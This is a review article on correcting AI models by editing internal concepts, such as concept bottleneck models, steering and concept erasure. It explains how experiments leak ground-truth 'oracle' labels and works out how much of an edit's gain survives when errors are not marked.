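# Correcting AI models through their internal concepts when the right answer is unknown

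## How concept-level correction works and why it can be circular

Concept-level correction means fixing an AI model's output by editing what the model represents internally, without retraining the model or overwriting its answer. The edits target concepts, here meaning properties people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the presence of a bone spur. The approach comes from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) states the premise behind much of this research, that anyone who understands what a model represents can find and correct its errors, and then tests it on medical triage.

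The standard example is bird identification, which comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A classifier predicts attributes such as wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, then predicts the species from those attributes alone. Suppose it predicts brown wings for a bird with black wings, and so names the wrong species. The experimenter replaces "brown" with "black" and reruns the last step, and the classifier names the right species.

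The experimenter knew the true colour because the dataset recorded it. A new photograph has no such label, so someone has to supply the colour. A birdwatcher who can see the wing could do this. But if they can only be sure of the colour by first knowing the species, the correction depends on the answer it is supposed to produce.

The overseer is the person or system responsible for catching and correcting a model's errors. Ground truth is the correct label or concept value for a case, as defined by the dataset or a panel of experts. Oracle information is any fact about the test case that an experiment uses but an overseer would not have in real use.

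### Concepts, activations, directions and probes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. For example, "black wings" is a concept because it is the same property in a crow and in a cormorant. A network may also hold concepts that people have no word for, but most research deals with those people can readily understand.

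A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers called activations, written as a vector h. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the language models that Basu and colleagues studied, has 3,584 activations per layer for each piece of text. The example here uses only two, h = (2, 1).

A direction is an arrow in the space of possible activations. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, corresponds to "black wings". Multiplying w and h = (2, 1) entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which measures how strongly the concept is present in h. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions like this. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

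A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. To build one for wing colour, a researcher collects photographs with and without black wings, records the activations for each photograph, and fits a weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The fitted weights form a direction, so w could have come from a probe. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. If they don't, editing the concept won't change the output.

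Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and name it accordingly, for example "text about birds". Edits can also target these named entries, which are usually called features.

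### Three kinds of edit

A concept intervention edits a model's internal representation of a human-understandable property in order to change the output. The most direct kind overwrites a value. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts c from the input x, then predicts the label y from those concepts alone, so changing one entry of c and recomputing y gives a new answer. Some of Koh and colleagues' bird models passed each yes/no attribute to the label predictor as an unbounded score, so the researchers could not simply write in a 1. They instead set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and to the 5th for "absent".

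Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to edit concepts in ordinary networks, which have no layer of named concepts. They train a probe on an intermediate layer, search for activations close to the originals that make the probe output the desired concept values, and feed those activations to the remaining layers. In their illustration, a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and editing concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" flips the prediction. The user may enter ground-truth values or only what they believe to be true.

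Steering adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets how much of it to add. With v equal to the w above and α = 3, the activations (2, 1) become (3.8, 3.4), and the strength of "black wings" goes from 2 to 5. A common way to find v is to average the activations over examples of wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of unwanted behaviour. Researchers have built a refusal direction for language models this way, from prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, and adding it makes refusals more likely. Because αv does not depend on the input, every input gets the same push unless a further rule, called a gate, decides when or how strongly to steer.

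The remaining kind of edit removes or rewrites a concept. The simplest way to remove a concept is to subtract the part of h that lies along its direction. In the example, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), where the strength of "black wings" is 0. One subtraction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the concept along another direction. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the step, aiming to ensure that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than by always guessing its most common value. *LEACE* (2023) achieves this with a single formula that changes the activations as little as possible on average. A typical use is to remove gender from the representation of a job application. Rewriting usually changes the model's weights, its permanent parameters, to replace one stored association with another, for example by replacing the name of a company's former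 chief executive with that of the current one.

### The founding test and its true concepts

The main evidence in 2020 came from knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models to grade arthritis on a four-level scale by first predicting ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. They simulated a radiologist with an "oracle", a lookup that returned the true value of any concept on request. They fixed the order of corrections beforehand using separate validation data, so it did not depend on the case being graded. After two corrections, the root mean square error, in units of the grade, fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

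One model's error, however, rose slightly when the experimenters gave it the true concept values. This model was a control, a bottleneck trained to heavily favour getting the grade right over getting the concepts right. Its internal entries still had names like "bone spur", but their numbers no longer lined up well with bone spurs, so a true value was an unfamiliar input to the next stage. Correct information about a case therefore does not guarantee a better answer. The same problem appears in current work. Lai, Yue and colleagues note in *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) that correcting only some of the wrong concepts can leave a prediction worse than correcting none.

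The source of the true values also matters. Crowdworkers had tagged each bird photograph, but their tags were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were tagged as having black wings, all crows were given black wings. During the test, the oracle returned these species-level values for whatever parts of the bird were visible. The experimenters therefore got the "true wing colour" of a test photograph by looking it up under the correct species, which is what the model was trying to predict. They called the results optimistic because the set-up assumes that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species always look alike.

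The X-ray concepts are better in this respect. Radiologists read them image by image, and most values came from a single reader, whereas two readers assigned the grade and a third settled certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that proper human studies would have to confirm it. Some of the concept values still depend on the grade, however. The study that supplied the X-rays assessed eight of the ten concepts only in participants who had a grade of at least 2, on the original five-level scale, in one knee at some visit. The experimenters filled in zeros for everybody else, so for those patients "no bone spur" was inferred from the grade rather than recorded by a radiologist.

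### The circularity

If the rule for choosing an edit needs the right answer to a case as an input, anyone who can follow the rule already has that answer and could give it without error. An experiment that uses such a rule may report a large gain over the uncorrected model, but the edited model can at best match an overseer who states the answer directly.

The dependence on the true label y is easy to miss when y guides the correction but is never entered into the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment that takes only misclassified cases and corrects one concept after another until the prediction matches the true label. This is a fair way to compare which order of corrections needs the fewest steps, but an overseer without the label would not know which cases to correct or when to stop. In a test of "human intervention",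 Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, pick the classes that their model most often gets wrong and insert the leading concept of the correct class. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an expert-guided edit that makes one concept count equally for the correct class, "barber chair", and the wrongly predicted class, "barbershop". On 100 samples, the edit fixed five predictions and broke two, for a net gain of three, but writing it requires knowing which of the two classes is correct.

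Laguna and colleagues are unusually open about this circularity. Their formal measure of how well interventions work lets the rule for choosing new concept values depend on the input, the predicted and true concepts, the predicted label, or even the true label y.

Knowing only that an output is wrong is a weaker form of oracle information, and how much it reveals depends on the task. If a model has to identify one of 200 bird species, knowing that its answer is wrong still leaves 199 candidates to choose from. On a yes/no question, such as whether a patient's message describes an emergency, knowing that the model is wrong reveals the answer.

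Experiments that use true values are still useful. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes ground-truth interventions, which replace a predicted concept with its correct value, from interventions that set the concept to a constant. Setting a constant requires no knowledge of the case and lets a researcher estimate how much the output depends on the concept. Ground-truth interventions also test whether the model's second stage uses correct concepts well. If it doesn't, as with the control model, there is little point in asking a real overseer to supply correct values.

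### When the circularity does not bite

The argument does not apply when a concept is easier to judge than the label. Koh and colleagues had this use in mind, since many people can tell the colour of a wing without being able to name the species. Such an overseer contributes information that does not come from y, and the model contributes the link from attributes to species. Laguna and colleagues grant that a specialist could in principle override the prediction directly, but they reply that concepts and outcomes are often related in nonlinear ways that the specialist may not know. A doctor may recognise fluid on a chest X-ray and still be unsure how to combine that finding with a dozen others.

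Correcting concepts helps less when they are close to the label. Radiologists use the knee concepts directly when they assign the arthritis grade, so someone who has judged all ten has done most of the grading. The concept judgements also have to be independent of the answer. For Lai and colleagues' breast-ultrasound data, two readers recorded six groups of descriptors, such as a lesion's margin and orientation, and a senior reader settled disagreements. The two readers did not see the pathology, the diagnosis or the model's predictions, so nobody could have copied the values from the label. Only tests with real users can show whether overseers outside a dataset judge concepts accurately enough.

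An overseer can also avoid the circularity by using old cases with known answers to build an edit, then applying it to a new case whose answer nobody knows. Steering directions work this way, and so does LEACE, which needs concept labels only when a researcher fits its formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a method that in principle does nearly the same job as LEACE. It removes a protected attribute by regression, but it needs the attribute's value for every item it processes. Of the two methods, an overseer who lacks the attribute for new cases can therefore use only LEACE.

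Carrying labels over works only as far as the new cases resemble the old ones, and Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction found on one kind of data may fail on another. The direction may also track which answer the model gives rather than whether that answer is right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, these models succeeded almost exactly when they output "contradiction" and failed when they output "entailment", so a direction computed from successes and failures is little more than the difference between the two labels. Steering along it pushes the model towards one answer regardless of the sentences, which corrects the cases where that answer is right and spoils others the model had right before.

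## Finding where the right answer enters an experiment

Readers can find oracle information in a published experiment by imagining a new case with every label column empty and trying to carry out each step of the methods section on it. Some steps will be impossible without the labels, usually because of one of six things: the value written into a concept, the choice of cases to edit, the choice of layer or concept within a case, the labelled errors used to derive a steering direction, the tuning of strength and layer, or the scoring.

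An overseer with no label for a new case can still use other knowledge. They may have labels on past cases, which are enough to train a probe or compute a steering direction. They may know that a concept should not matter in general, such as gender in a job application, without knowing anything about the applicant. They may also be able to judge whether a concept fits the new case. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives an example in which a model labels a photograph "barbershop" because it responds strongly to the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph shows no such sign. Anyone can see that the sign is missing and delete the concept without knowing the right class. However, the experimenters already knew that the model had misclassified this photograph, and an overseer would first have to find it among all the others.

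### Making the edit

The right answer is easiest to spot when it enters through the value written into the concept. Papers often say in the introduction that a user supplies this value, then take it from a dataset in the methods. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a user who overwrites predicted concepts, then simulates that user by "replacing the model's predicted concepts with the corresponding ground-truth concepts". Other signs are the terms "oracle", "gold" and "labeled as present". The phrase "test-time intervention" doesn't rule out use of the right answer, since it only specifies when the edit happens. An overseer can supply the value if they can judge the concept without the label, but not if the dataset derived the value from the label, as with the species-level bird attributes.

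The phrase "on misclassified samples" is a sign that an experiment used the right answer to choose its cases. *LogicCBMs* (2025) uses it for a test that takes misclassified birds and replaces four, eight or ten randomly chosen concepts with their true values. Although the concepts are chosen at random, picking out the misclassified birds requires the correct labels. Without the labels, an overseer would have to edit every case or use another sign of likely error, such as low confidence.

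Within a case, someone still has to decide which concept to correct first. *SL-CBM* (2026) compares several ranking rules. One uses the model's uncertainty about each concept, and another uses the concept's contribution to the prediction. An overseer could compute both from the model alone. Another rule ranks concepts by "loss on concept prediction", which is how far the predicted value is from the true one. This puts the model's worst mistakes first, but nobody can compute it without the true values. The ranking in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* depends on the true class, because its derivation starts from a hypothetical set of concept values that would make the model predict that class.

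Steering experiments have the same problem when the experimenter tries every layer on each prompt and keeps whichever gave the right answer. The phrase "best layer per example" is a sign of this. If the experimenter instead fixes a single layer in advance for all prompts, they don't need to know the right answer to the current one.

### Preparing the edit

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) build a steering direction for code safety by contrasting safe prompts with malicious ones. Someone had to label those prompts, but an overseer can do that before any new prompt arrives.

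A direction built from past errors can be legitimate but unusable if applying it requires knowing the right answer for a new case. Suppose an experimenter takes old photographs of crows, subtracts the average activations of the misclassified ones from those of the correctly classified ones, and adds the difference to the activations for every misclassified crow in the test set. The direction comes entirely from past cases, but to apply it, an overseer would need to know that a new photograph shows a crow and that the model has missed it. The phrase "for each class" in the description of a direction is a reason to check how the experiment picks the class for a test case.

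Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, distinguishes past from present labels unusually clearly. Zhang trains gates that decide whether a language model should revise its first answer. True answers define what a gate learns from training cases, but the gate doesn't see them when it runs. One chart shows the model's confidence in the correct answer, which Zhang warns in the caption is "not a deployable gate input". Zhang also calls the gate results exploratory, because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm for every setting that the evaluation data stayed separate from the fitting data.

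Tuning is harder to judge, because every steering experiment has to choose a strength. Too little has no effect, and too much degrades the model's output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out the effect of steering strength for a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each next word by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. M is the word's average log probability after the wanted examples minus its average after the unwanted ones.

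Suppose that answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, and that their values of M are 2, 1 and 0. Without steering, C leads. At α = 1.5, B leads with 40%. At α = 3, A leads with 78%. An experimenter who may pick α separately for each question, and keeps the value that works, is therefore choosing which of the three answers comes out on top.

B's probability rises and then falls as the strength α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words behave this way in their simplified model, and their experiments on eleven language models support the theory. The peak comes at different strengths for different inputs, which they take as a reason to adapt the strength to each prompt. An overseer who doesn't know the right answer would need a way to choose the strength without using that answer.

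Choosing one strength for all cases reveals much less about the right answers than choosing one for each case, and a strength chosen from past cases reveals nothing about the present one. Choosing it on the test set still inflates the result. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 layers and 10 strengths on 100 yes/no questions, and all 200 settings produce random answers. If the settings are independent, the best one will still score about 64%. Real settings resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller. Readers who see a phrase such as "we report the best α" should check whether α was chosen on a separate set of validation cases.

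### Scoring the result

Scoring always needs labels, so using them there is not a problem, but it matters which cases the score omits. *LogicCBMs* defines success as the share of misclassified samples that become correct. The test contains no correctly classified samples, so an edit could make the model misclassify half the samples it had classified correctly without lowering the score.

A test set in which every example has the same right answer has a similar effect. Suppose all 100 messages in a test set describe emergencies, and a model misses 40 of them. An edit that makes the model answer "emergency" to everything corrects all 40. It would also send every healthy person to hospital, but the test can't detect this because it includes no messages from healthy people. An overseer faces both kinds of message without knowing which is which, so a useful score must cover both.

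A study can keep the right answer out of one step of an experiment and still use it in another. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests its main intervention on the full test sets of two image collections, not only on the model's errors. But the intervention strengthens every concept that the labels mark as present, so it still depends on the true concept values.

### An audit of Caption Bottleneck Models

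Cagliyan and colleagues classify images through text. For the datasets relevant here, a multimodal model writes five captions for each image, a filter removes any class names, and a text classifier predicts the class from the remaining text. The concepts are phrases from the captions. To find them, the researchers take correctly classified training images, delete candidate phrases from their captions, and measure how much the classifier's score for the true class drops. They then group similar phrases and rank the groups for each class.

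For the intervention, they select the 20 classes the model most often gets wrong. They add the top-ranked phrase for the true class to the captions of each test image from these classes and rerun the classifier. Accuracy rises from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals), and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

| Entry point | What the experiment does | Could an overseer do the same? |
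|---|---|---|
| Value | Inserts a phrase that belongs to the true class | No |
| Choice of cases | Edits all test images from the 20 most misclassified classes | No. Past cases can show which classes are hard, but not which new images belong to them |
| Choice of concept | Takes the top-ranked phrase for the true class of each image | No |
| Labelled past cases | Finds the phrases in correctly classified training images | Yes |
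| Tuning | Inserts one phrase, with no strength to set | Yes |
| Scoring | Counts right and wrong answers within the 20 classes | Any spoiled answers count, but the other classes are missing |

The inserted value is the most serious problem. In the usual bottleneck experiment, the experimenter inserts something that the dataset records about the image. Here the phrase comes from the right class, and the procedure inserts it whether or not the image shows that feature. The filter removed the class names so that the classifier would have to rely on descriptions, but inserting the most telling phrase for the right class restores much of the information that the filter removed.

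The edit also gets only 55.5% of the birds right, when anyone able to make it could simply name the species.

Cagliyan and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether their phrases matter to the classifier, and it works as that test. Phrases found in training captions shift predictions on new images in the expected direction, so the classifier does use them, and readers can learn something about how it recognises a class from a list of its top phrases. The researchers could test correction by having someone who doesn't know the species describe one visible feature of the bird in each test image, then adding that description to the image's captions.

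### The precedent in language-model self-correction

The same problem appeared in language model research in 2023. In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Papers on two such methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that these gains depended on using the true labels to decide when to stop. After each round, the experiment compared the model's answer with the label and stopped if they matched, so the model revised only wrong answers.

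With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its accuracy instead fell to 74.7% after two rounds. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, accuracy went from 75.8% to 89.7% with the labels and to 41.8% without them. Huang and colleagues concluded that the gains with labels were only "indicative of an oracle's performance".

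In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single bit of oracle information helps models correct their answers. They gave five models a mathematical reasoning test with four options per question and told them only whether their first answer was right. All five scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they revised without this information. But a model that drops its first choice and guesses among the other three would fix a third of its errors by chance. The five models fixed between 16.8% and 41.3% of their errors, and two did far worse than guessing would. All five kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, which accounts for most of the benefit for the weaker models.

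The 2023 finding no longer holds in every case. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without giving them labels. The largest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must find true/false values that meet a list of conditions. A solution may be hard to find, but anyone can check it by substituting the values, just as many people can check a wing's colour without being able to name the bird. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which are much harder to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6% of all questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%.

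Mathematical proofs can also be checked without an answer key. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof, list the errors in it and revise. They accepted a proof only after it had passed five checks by the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the method solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% by choosing the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang attribute part of the improvement to the extra room for reasoning rather than to finding errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) builds the checking into training by teaching a model to identify flaws in proofs without reference solutions.

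Results elsewhere are still mixed. GPT-5.2's score on Tao and colleagues' test fell from 84.2% to 83.1% when it revised its answers. Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of open-weight model and task. Reasoning models also recheck their work before answering, but *First Try Matters* (2025) found that they do so more often on easy problems than on hard ones, so the amount of rechecking is a poor guide to where the errors are.

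In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested one correction method with and without an oracle. When the oracle marked the wrong answers, the method improved accuracy by 20–40%. When the models checked themselves, it made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers then added a safeguard that returns the first answer unless the model has judged the revised one correct. The safeguard turned the loss into a net gain, and an overseer could apply it without labels. However, the researchers designed it after seeing which revisions had spoiled the most right answers, so part of the gain may come from tuning on labelled results.

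### What oracle tests can establish

A model may have a layer of named concepts but get its answer without using them, in which case the names don't explain the answer. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this by intervening to set concepts to correct and incorrect values. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to both.

*REC-CBM* (2026) applies the idea to a model that grades students' written answers against a rubric. Giving the model the true rubric judgements raises its accuracy. On one dataset, replacing four of the eight judgements with wrong ones cuts accuracy from 70% to 27.5%, and replacing them with random ones cuts it to 37.5%. The paper concludes that the model relies on these judgements to grade. These results support the claim that a teacher can move the grade in a predictable direction by changing a judgement, but they don't establish whether the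 teacher would notice which judgements need changing.

The shuffled control in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* strengthens the same number of concepts per image but breaks the match between each label and its place in the model. The results indicate that the benefit depends on that match, which rules out the explanation that strengthening any few concepts would be enough. The control can't show where an overseer would get the labels.

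Oracle tests also give an upper bound on how well correction can work, at least for a given kind of edit and rule for choosing concepts. The bound is most informative when it is low. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which tests bottleneck models on synthetic data, one architecture's accuracy falls from 86.9% to 83.4% when at most one concept per case is corrected to its true value, so real overseers have little reason to try that edit. In another architecture, perfect corrections barely change the prediction because the model replaces each corrected concept with a learned code for "present" or "absent", and the two codes are almost identical for two of the three concepts that determine the label. Only a test with true values could distinguish this fault from mistakes by the overseer.

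A high upper bound is weaker evidence. In the same study, a standard bottleneck model starts at 83.9% and reaches 95.2% after at most one perfect correction per case. It reaches 89.8% with corrections from the study's "expert" condition and 84.7% with corrections from a language model. Allowing up to three corrections raises the score with perfect corrections to 96.6% but lowers the score with expert corrections to 89.0%. An experiment that used only true values for corrections would have suggested that more corrections are better.

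## Calculating what is left when errors are not marked

Three rates determine how much of an edit's gain remains when the overseer doesn't know which outputs are wrong. The error rate e is the share of outputs that are wrong before the edit. The correction rate c is the share of those wrong outputs that the edit makes right, and the disruption rate d is the share of originally right outputs that it makes wrong.

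### Net gain and retained fraction

If a share e of outputs are wrong and editing corrects a share c of those, editing only the known errors raises accuracy by ec. Editing every output makes the same corrections but also spoils a share d of the right outputs, which are 1 − e of the total. An overseer may also have a detector, meaning anything that flags outputs as suspect, such as a low confidence score. Suppose it flags a share t of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones, and the overseer edits only what it flags. For either method, the retained fraction is the net gain in accuracy divided by ec, which gives the part of the errors-only gain that remains.

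| What the overseer edits | Net gain | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors only | ec | 100% |
| Every output | ec − (1 − e)d | 1 − (1 − e)d/(ec) |
| Flagged outputs | tec − f(1 − e)d | t − f(1 − e)d/(ec) |

With a detector, the edit raises accuracy only if t/f is greater than (1 − e)d/(ec).

Suppose an edit corrects 24% of wrong outputs and disrupts 6% of right ones. On a model that gets 500 of 1,000 cases wrong, it corrects 120 and disrupts 30. The net gain is 90, which retains 75% of what the experimenter would gain by editing only the errors. On a model that gets 50 of 1,000 wrong, the same edit corrects 12 and disrupts 57, so the retained fraction is −375%. A detector that flags 80% of the errors (t) and 10% of the right outputs (f) would produce a small net gain. On average, the edit would then correct 9.6 cases and disrupt 5.7, which retains about 33%. This detector's t/f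 is 8, above the break-even value of 4.75.

The same edit therefore has a worse effect on accuracy when the model is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Without a detector, the edit in the example raises accuracy only if the error rate is above d/(c + d), which is 20%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for any extra step that revises a model's answers. A model with 75% accuracy has three right answers for every wrong one, and a model with 95% accuracy has 19. At 95%, no correction rate can make up for a disruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. The edit in the example disrupts 6% of right answers, so it would lower accuracy even if it corrected every error.

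For the same reason, tests on unusually hard cases make an edit look more effective than it would be on typical cases. Cagliyan and colleagues tested their edit on the 20 classes that their model most often got wrong, where it misclassified 58.3% of the birds. At that error rate, the edit in the example would keep 82% of its errors-only gain.

In *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026), Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, already answered 87.4% of 340 questions about where objects are in a picture correctly. A general prompt to reason again, applied to every answer, lowered accuracy to 76.2%. Calculated from the reported rates, the prompt corrected 8 wrong answers and made 46 right answers wrong. Choosing among three more specific prompts, based on how each answer had reacted to changes in the image or question, corrected 9 wrong answers and made 8 right answers wrong.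 Nearly all the improvement over the general prompt came from spoiling fewer right answers.

### When a detector chooses the cases

Acting on an accurate detector's predictions can still lower success. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to predict when an AI agent was about to fail a task. It scored 0.94 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On a question-answering test, they undid the agent's last action whenever the detector predicted failure. Success fell by 2.3 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B, 1.6 for GLM-4.7 and about 26 for MiniMax-M2.1. If they had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success would have risen by 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0 points. The fractions of the gain retained are therefore about −30%, −34% and below −600%.

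The same kind of intervention helped on simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time in a pilot. Intervening corrected about 12% of the failures but ruined about 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. In the full test, the best variant raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The formula for flagged outputs assumes that c and d are the same among flagged cases as among all cases. They may differ, because the right outputs that a detector flags are those that look most like errors, and these may be easier to spoil. In Reitich's data, the rates differed between short and long school mathematics problems. One model wrote two answers to each problem, and another model chose between them. On problems of one to three sentences, where the original answer was right 78% of the time, this step corrected an estimated 14% of errors and spoiled 0.7%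 of right answers. On problems of six or more sentences, where the original answer was right 54% of the time, it corrected 4% and spoiled 7.5%. A detector that flagged long problems would find more errors, yet acting on its flags would lower accuracy. Reitich calls this result exploratory because it rests on 134 long problems and a feature chosen after trying six.

An overseer can avoid the assumption by measuring c and d on past cases, counting only flagged cases in the totals. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steer language models that must choose between calling a tool, asking the user for information, answering directly and declining. A gate flags the cases to steer. With the model Phi-3.5-mini, steering spoiled 52 of the 264 decisions that had been right, or 20%. But the gate had flagged only 93 of those 264, so steering spoiled 56% of the flagged right decisions.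 The formula should use the 56%, because f already accounts for the decisions that the gate did not flag. With a higher threshold, steering still spoiled more than half of the right decisions that the gate flagged.

The same issue affects a result in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which tests a gated correction of medical answers. The correction fully repaired 12.6% of all wrong answers and 15.2% of those where the gate fired. The report takes this as a sign that the gate fires on cases with more potential for correction. But the edit cannot repair an answer if the gate does not fire, so the rate among gated answers would be higher even if the gate fired at random.

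### Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports both rates for full test sets, so readers can calculate the retained fraction directly. The test sets were 50,000 ImageNet photographs of objects and animals and 5,790 photographs from the CUB bird collection. The main edit strengthens every concept labelled as present. The experimenters tried it at three strengths, each a multiple of the 90th percentile of positive scores.

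| Test set | Strength | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Net change in right outputs | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 41.08% | 2.67% | +2,660 | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 51.06% | 7.80% | +1,474 | 32% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 52.81% | 17.28% | −2,240 | −46% |
| CUB | 0.5 | 60.67% | 9.92% | +388 | 47% |
| CUB | 1 | 61.12% | 17.82% | +44 | 5% |
| CUB | 2 | 59.43% | 24.46% | −273 | −34% |

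The mildest edit raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB. On ImageNet, a test on errors alone would have led the experimenters to choose the strongest edit instead, which corrects the most errors but leaves the model less accurate than before. It would also have made the mildest edit look almost twice as valuable on CUB (a gain of 14.3 percentage points) as on ImageNet (7.5 points). With disruptions included, the gains are 6.7 points on CUB and 5.3 on ImageNet.

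The 71% and 47% are what remains when no one knows which outputs are wrong. But the edit also uses the true concept labels for every image, and these may reveal the class. The labels came from an object detector, which the researchers ran on each training image using only the concepts on the true class's list. If they labelled the test images in the same way, every concept marked as present came from the list for the right answer. In a separate test, switching off all concepts outside each image's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, without any information about which of the listed concepts the image showed. The paper presents this test as a diagnostic because it depends on the annotations. The result suggests that the list alone helps identify the class, so an overseer who had to judge the concepts unaided could retain much less than 71%.

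In the shuffled-label control described earlier, the mildest edit gave an accuracy of 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB. With the correct labels, accuracy was 6.0 points higher on ImageNet (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 6.2) and 29.6 points higher on CUB (28.5 to 30.8). But an overseer would otherwise leave the model unedited, so the relevant gain on CUB is the 6.7 points over no edit. The control also gives a rough idea of how much bad labels could reduce accuracy. Shuffled labels left the model almost 23 points worse than no edit on CUB, and less than one point worse on ImageNet.

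### Unequal costs and changes from wrong to wrong

Accuracy gives equal weight to correcting an error and spoiling a right answer. If spoiling a right answer is k times as bad as leaving a wrong one, the overseer can replace d with kd in the formulas. The mildest ImageNet edit corrects 3.4 errors for each output it spoils, so it does more harm than good when k exceeds 3.4. On CUB the limit is 1.9.

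Editing can also be worthwhile when the errors it corrects are more harmful than the ones it introduces. Suppose that an edit to a medical triage model corrects missed emergencies, and its only side effect is false alarms that are each a tenth as harmful. The edit that corrected 12 cases and spoiled 57 would then be worth applying to everyone, because the 57 false alarms would do as much harm as 5.7 missed emergencies. Some studies instead measure harm and benefit by the change in loss, a score that also reflects changes in the model's confidence.

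When a task has more than two possible answers, an edit can replace one wrong answer with another. In Li and Li's test of Phi-3.5-mini, the gate flagged 200 errors of the kinds it was meant to catch. Steering moved 107 of them to the right action and 46 to a different wrong action, and left 47 unchanged. In one example, the model should have declined a request that its tools could not handle. It called a flight-search tool before steering and asked the user for a flight number after it. Both responses are wrong, so accuracy is the same, but one may do more harm than the other. Steering changed 77% of the flagged errors but corrected only 54%, so the share of errors an edit changes is a poor estimate of the share it corrects.

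### Small counts and paired tests

Experiments often estimate disruption from very few cases. For another model, Qwen3-8B, Li and Li's gate flagged only six right decisions, and steering disrupted none of them. The true disruption rate could still be as high as 39%, because at that rate all six would stay right about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 flagged right decisions with no disruptions. For Gemma-2-9B, steering disrupted one of 11 flagged right decisions. The Clopper–Pearson method, available in the statistics library *evalci* (2026), gives a 95% interval from 0.2% to 41%.

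Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying an intervention. This takes little effort, but the pilot may include too few cases of the rarer outcome to give a reliable estimate. With 50 tasks, an agent that succeeds 11% of the time yields about five successes from which to estimate disruption, and a model that is right 95% of the time yields two or three errors from which to estimate correction.

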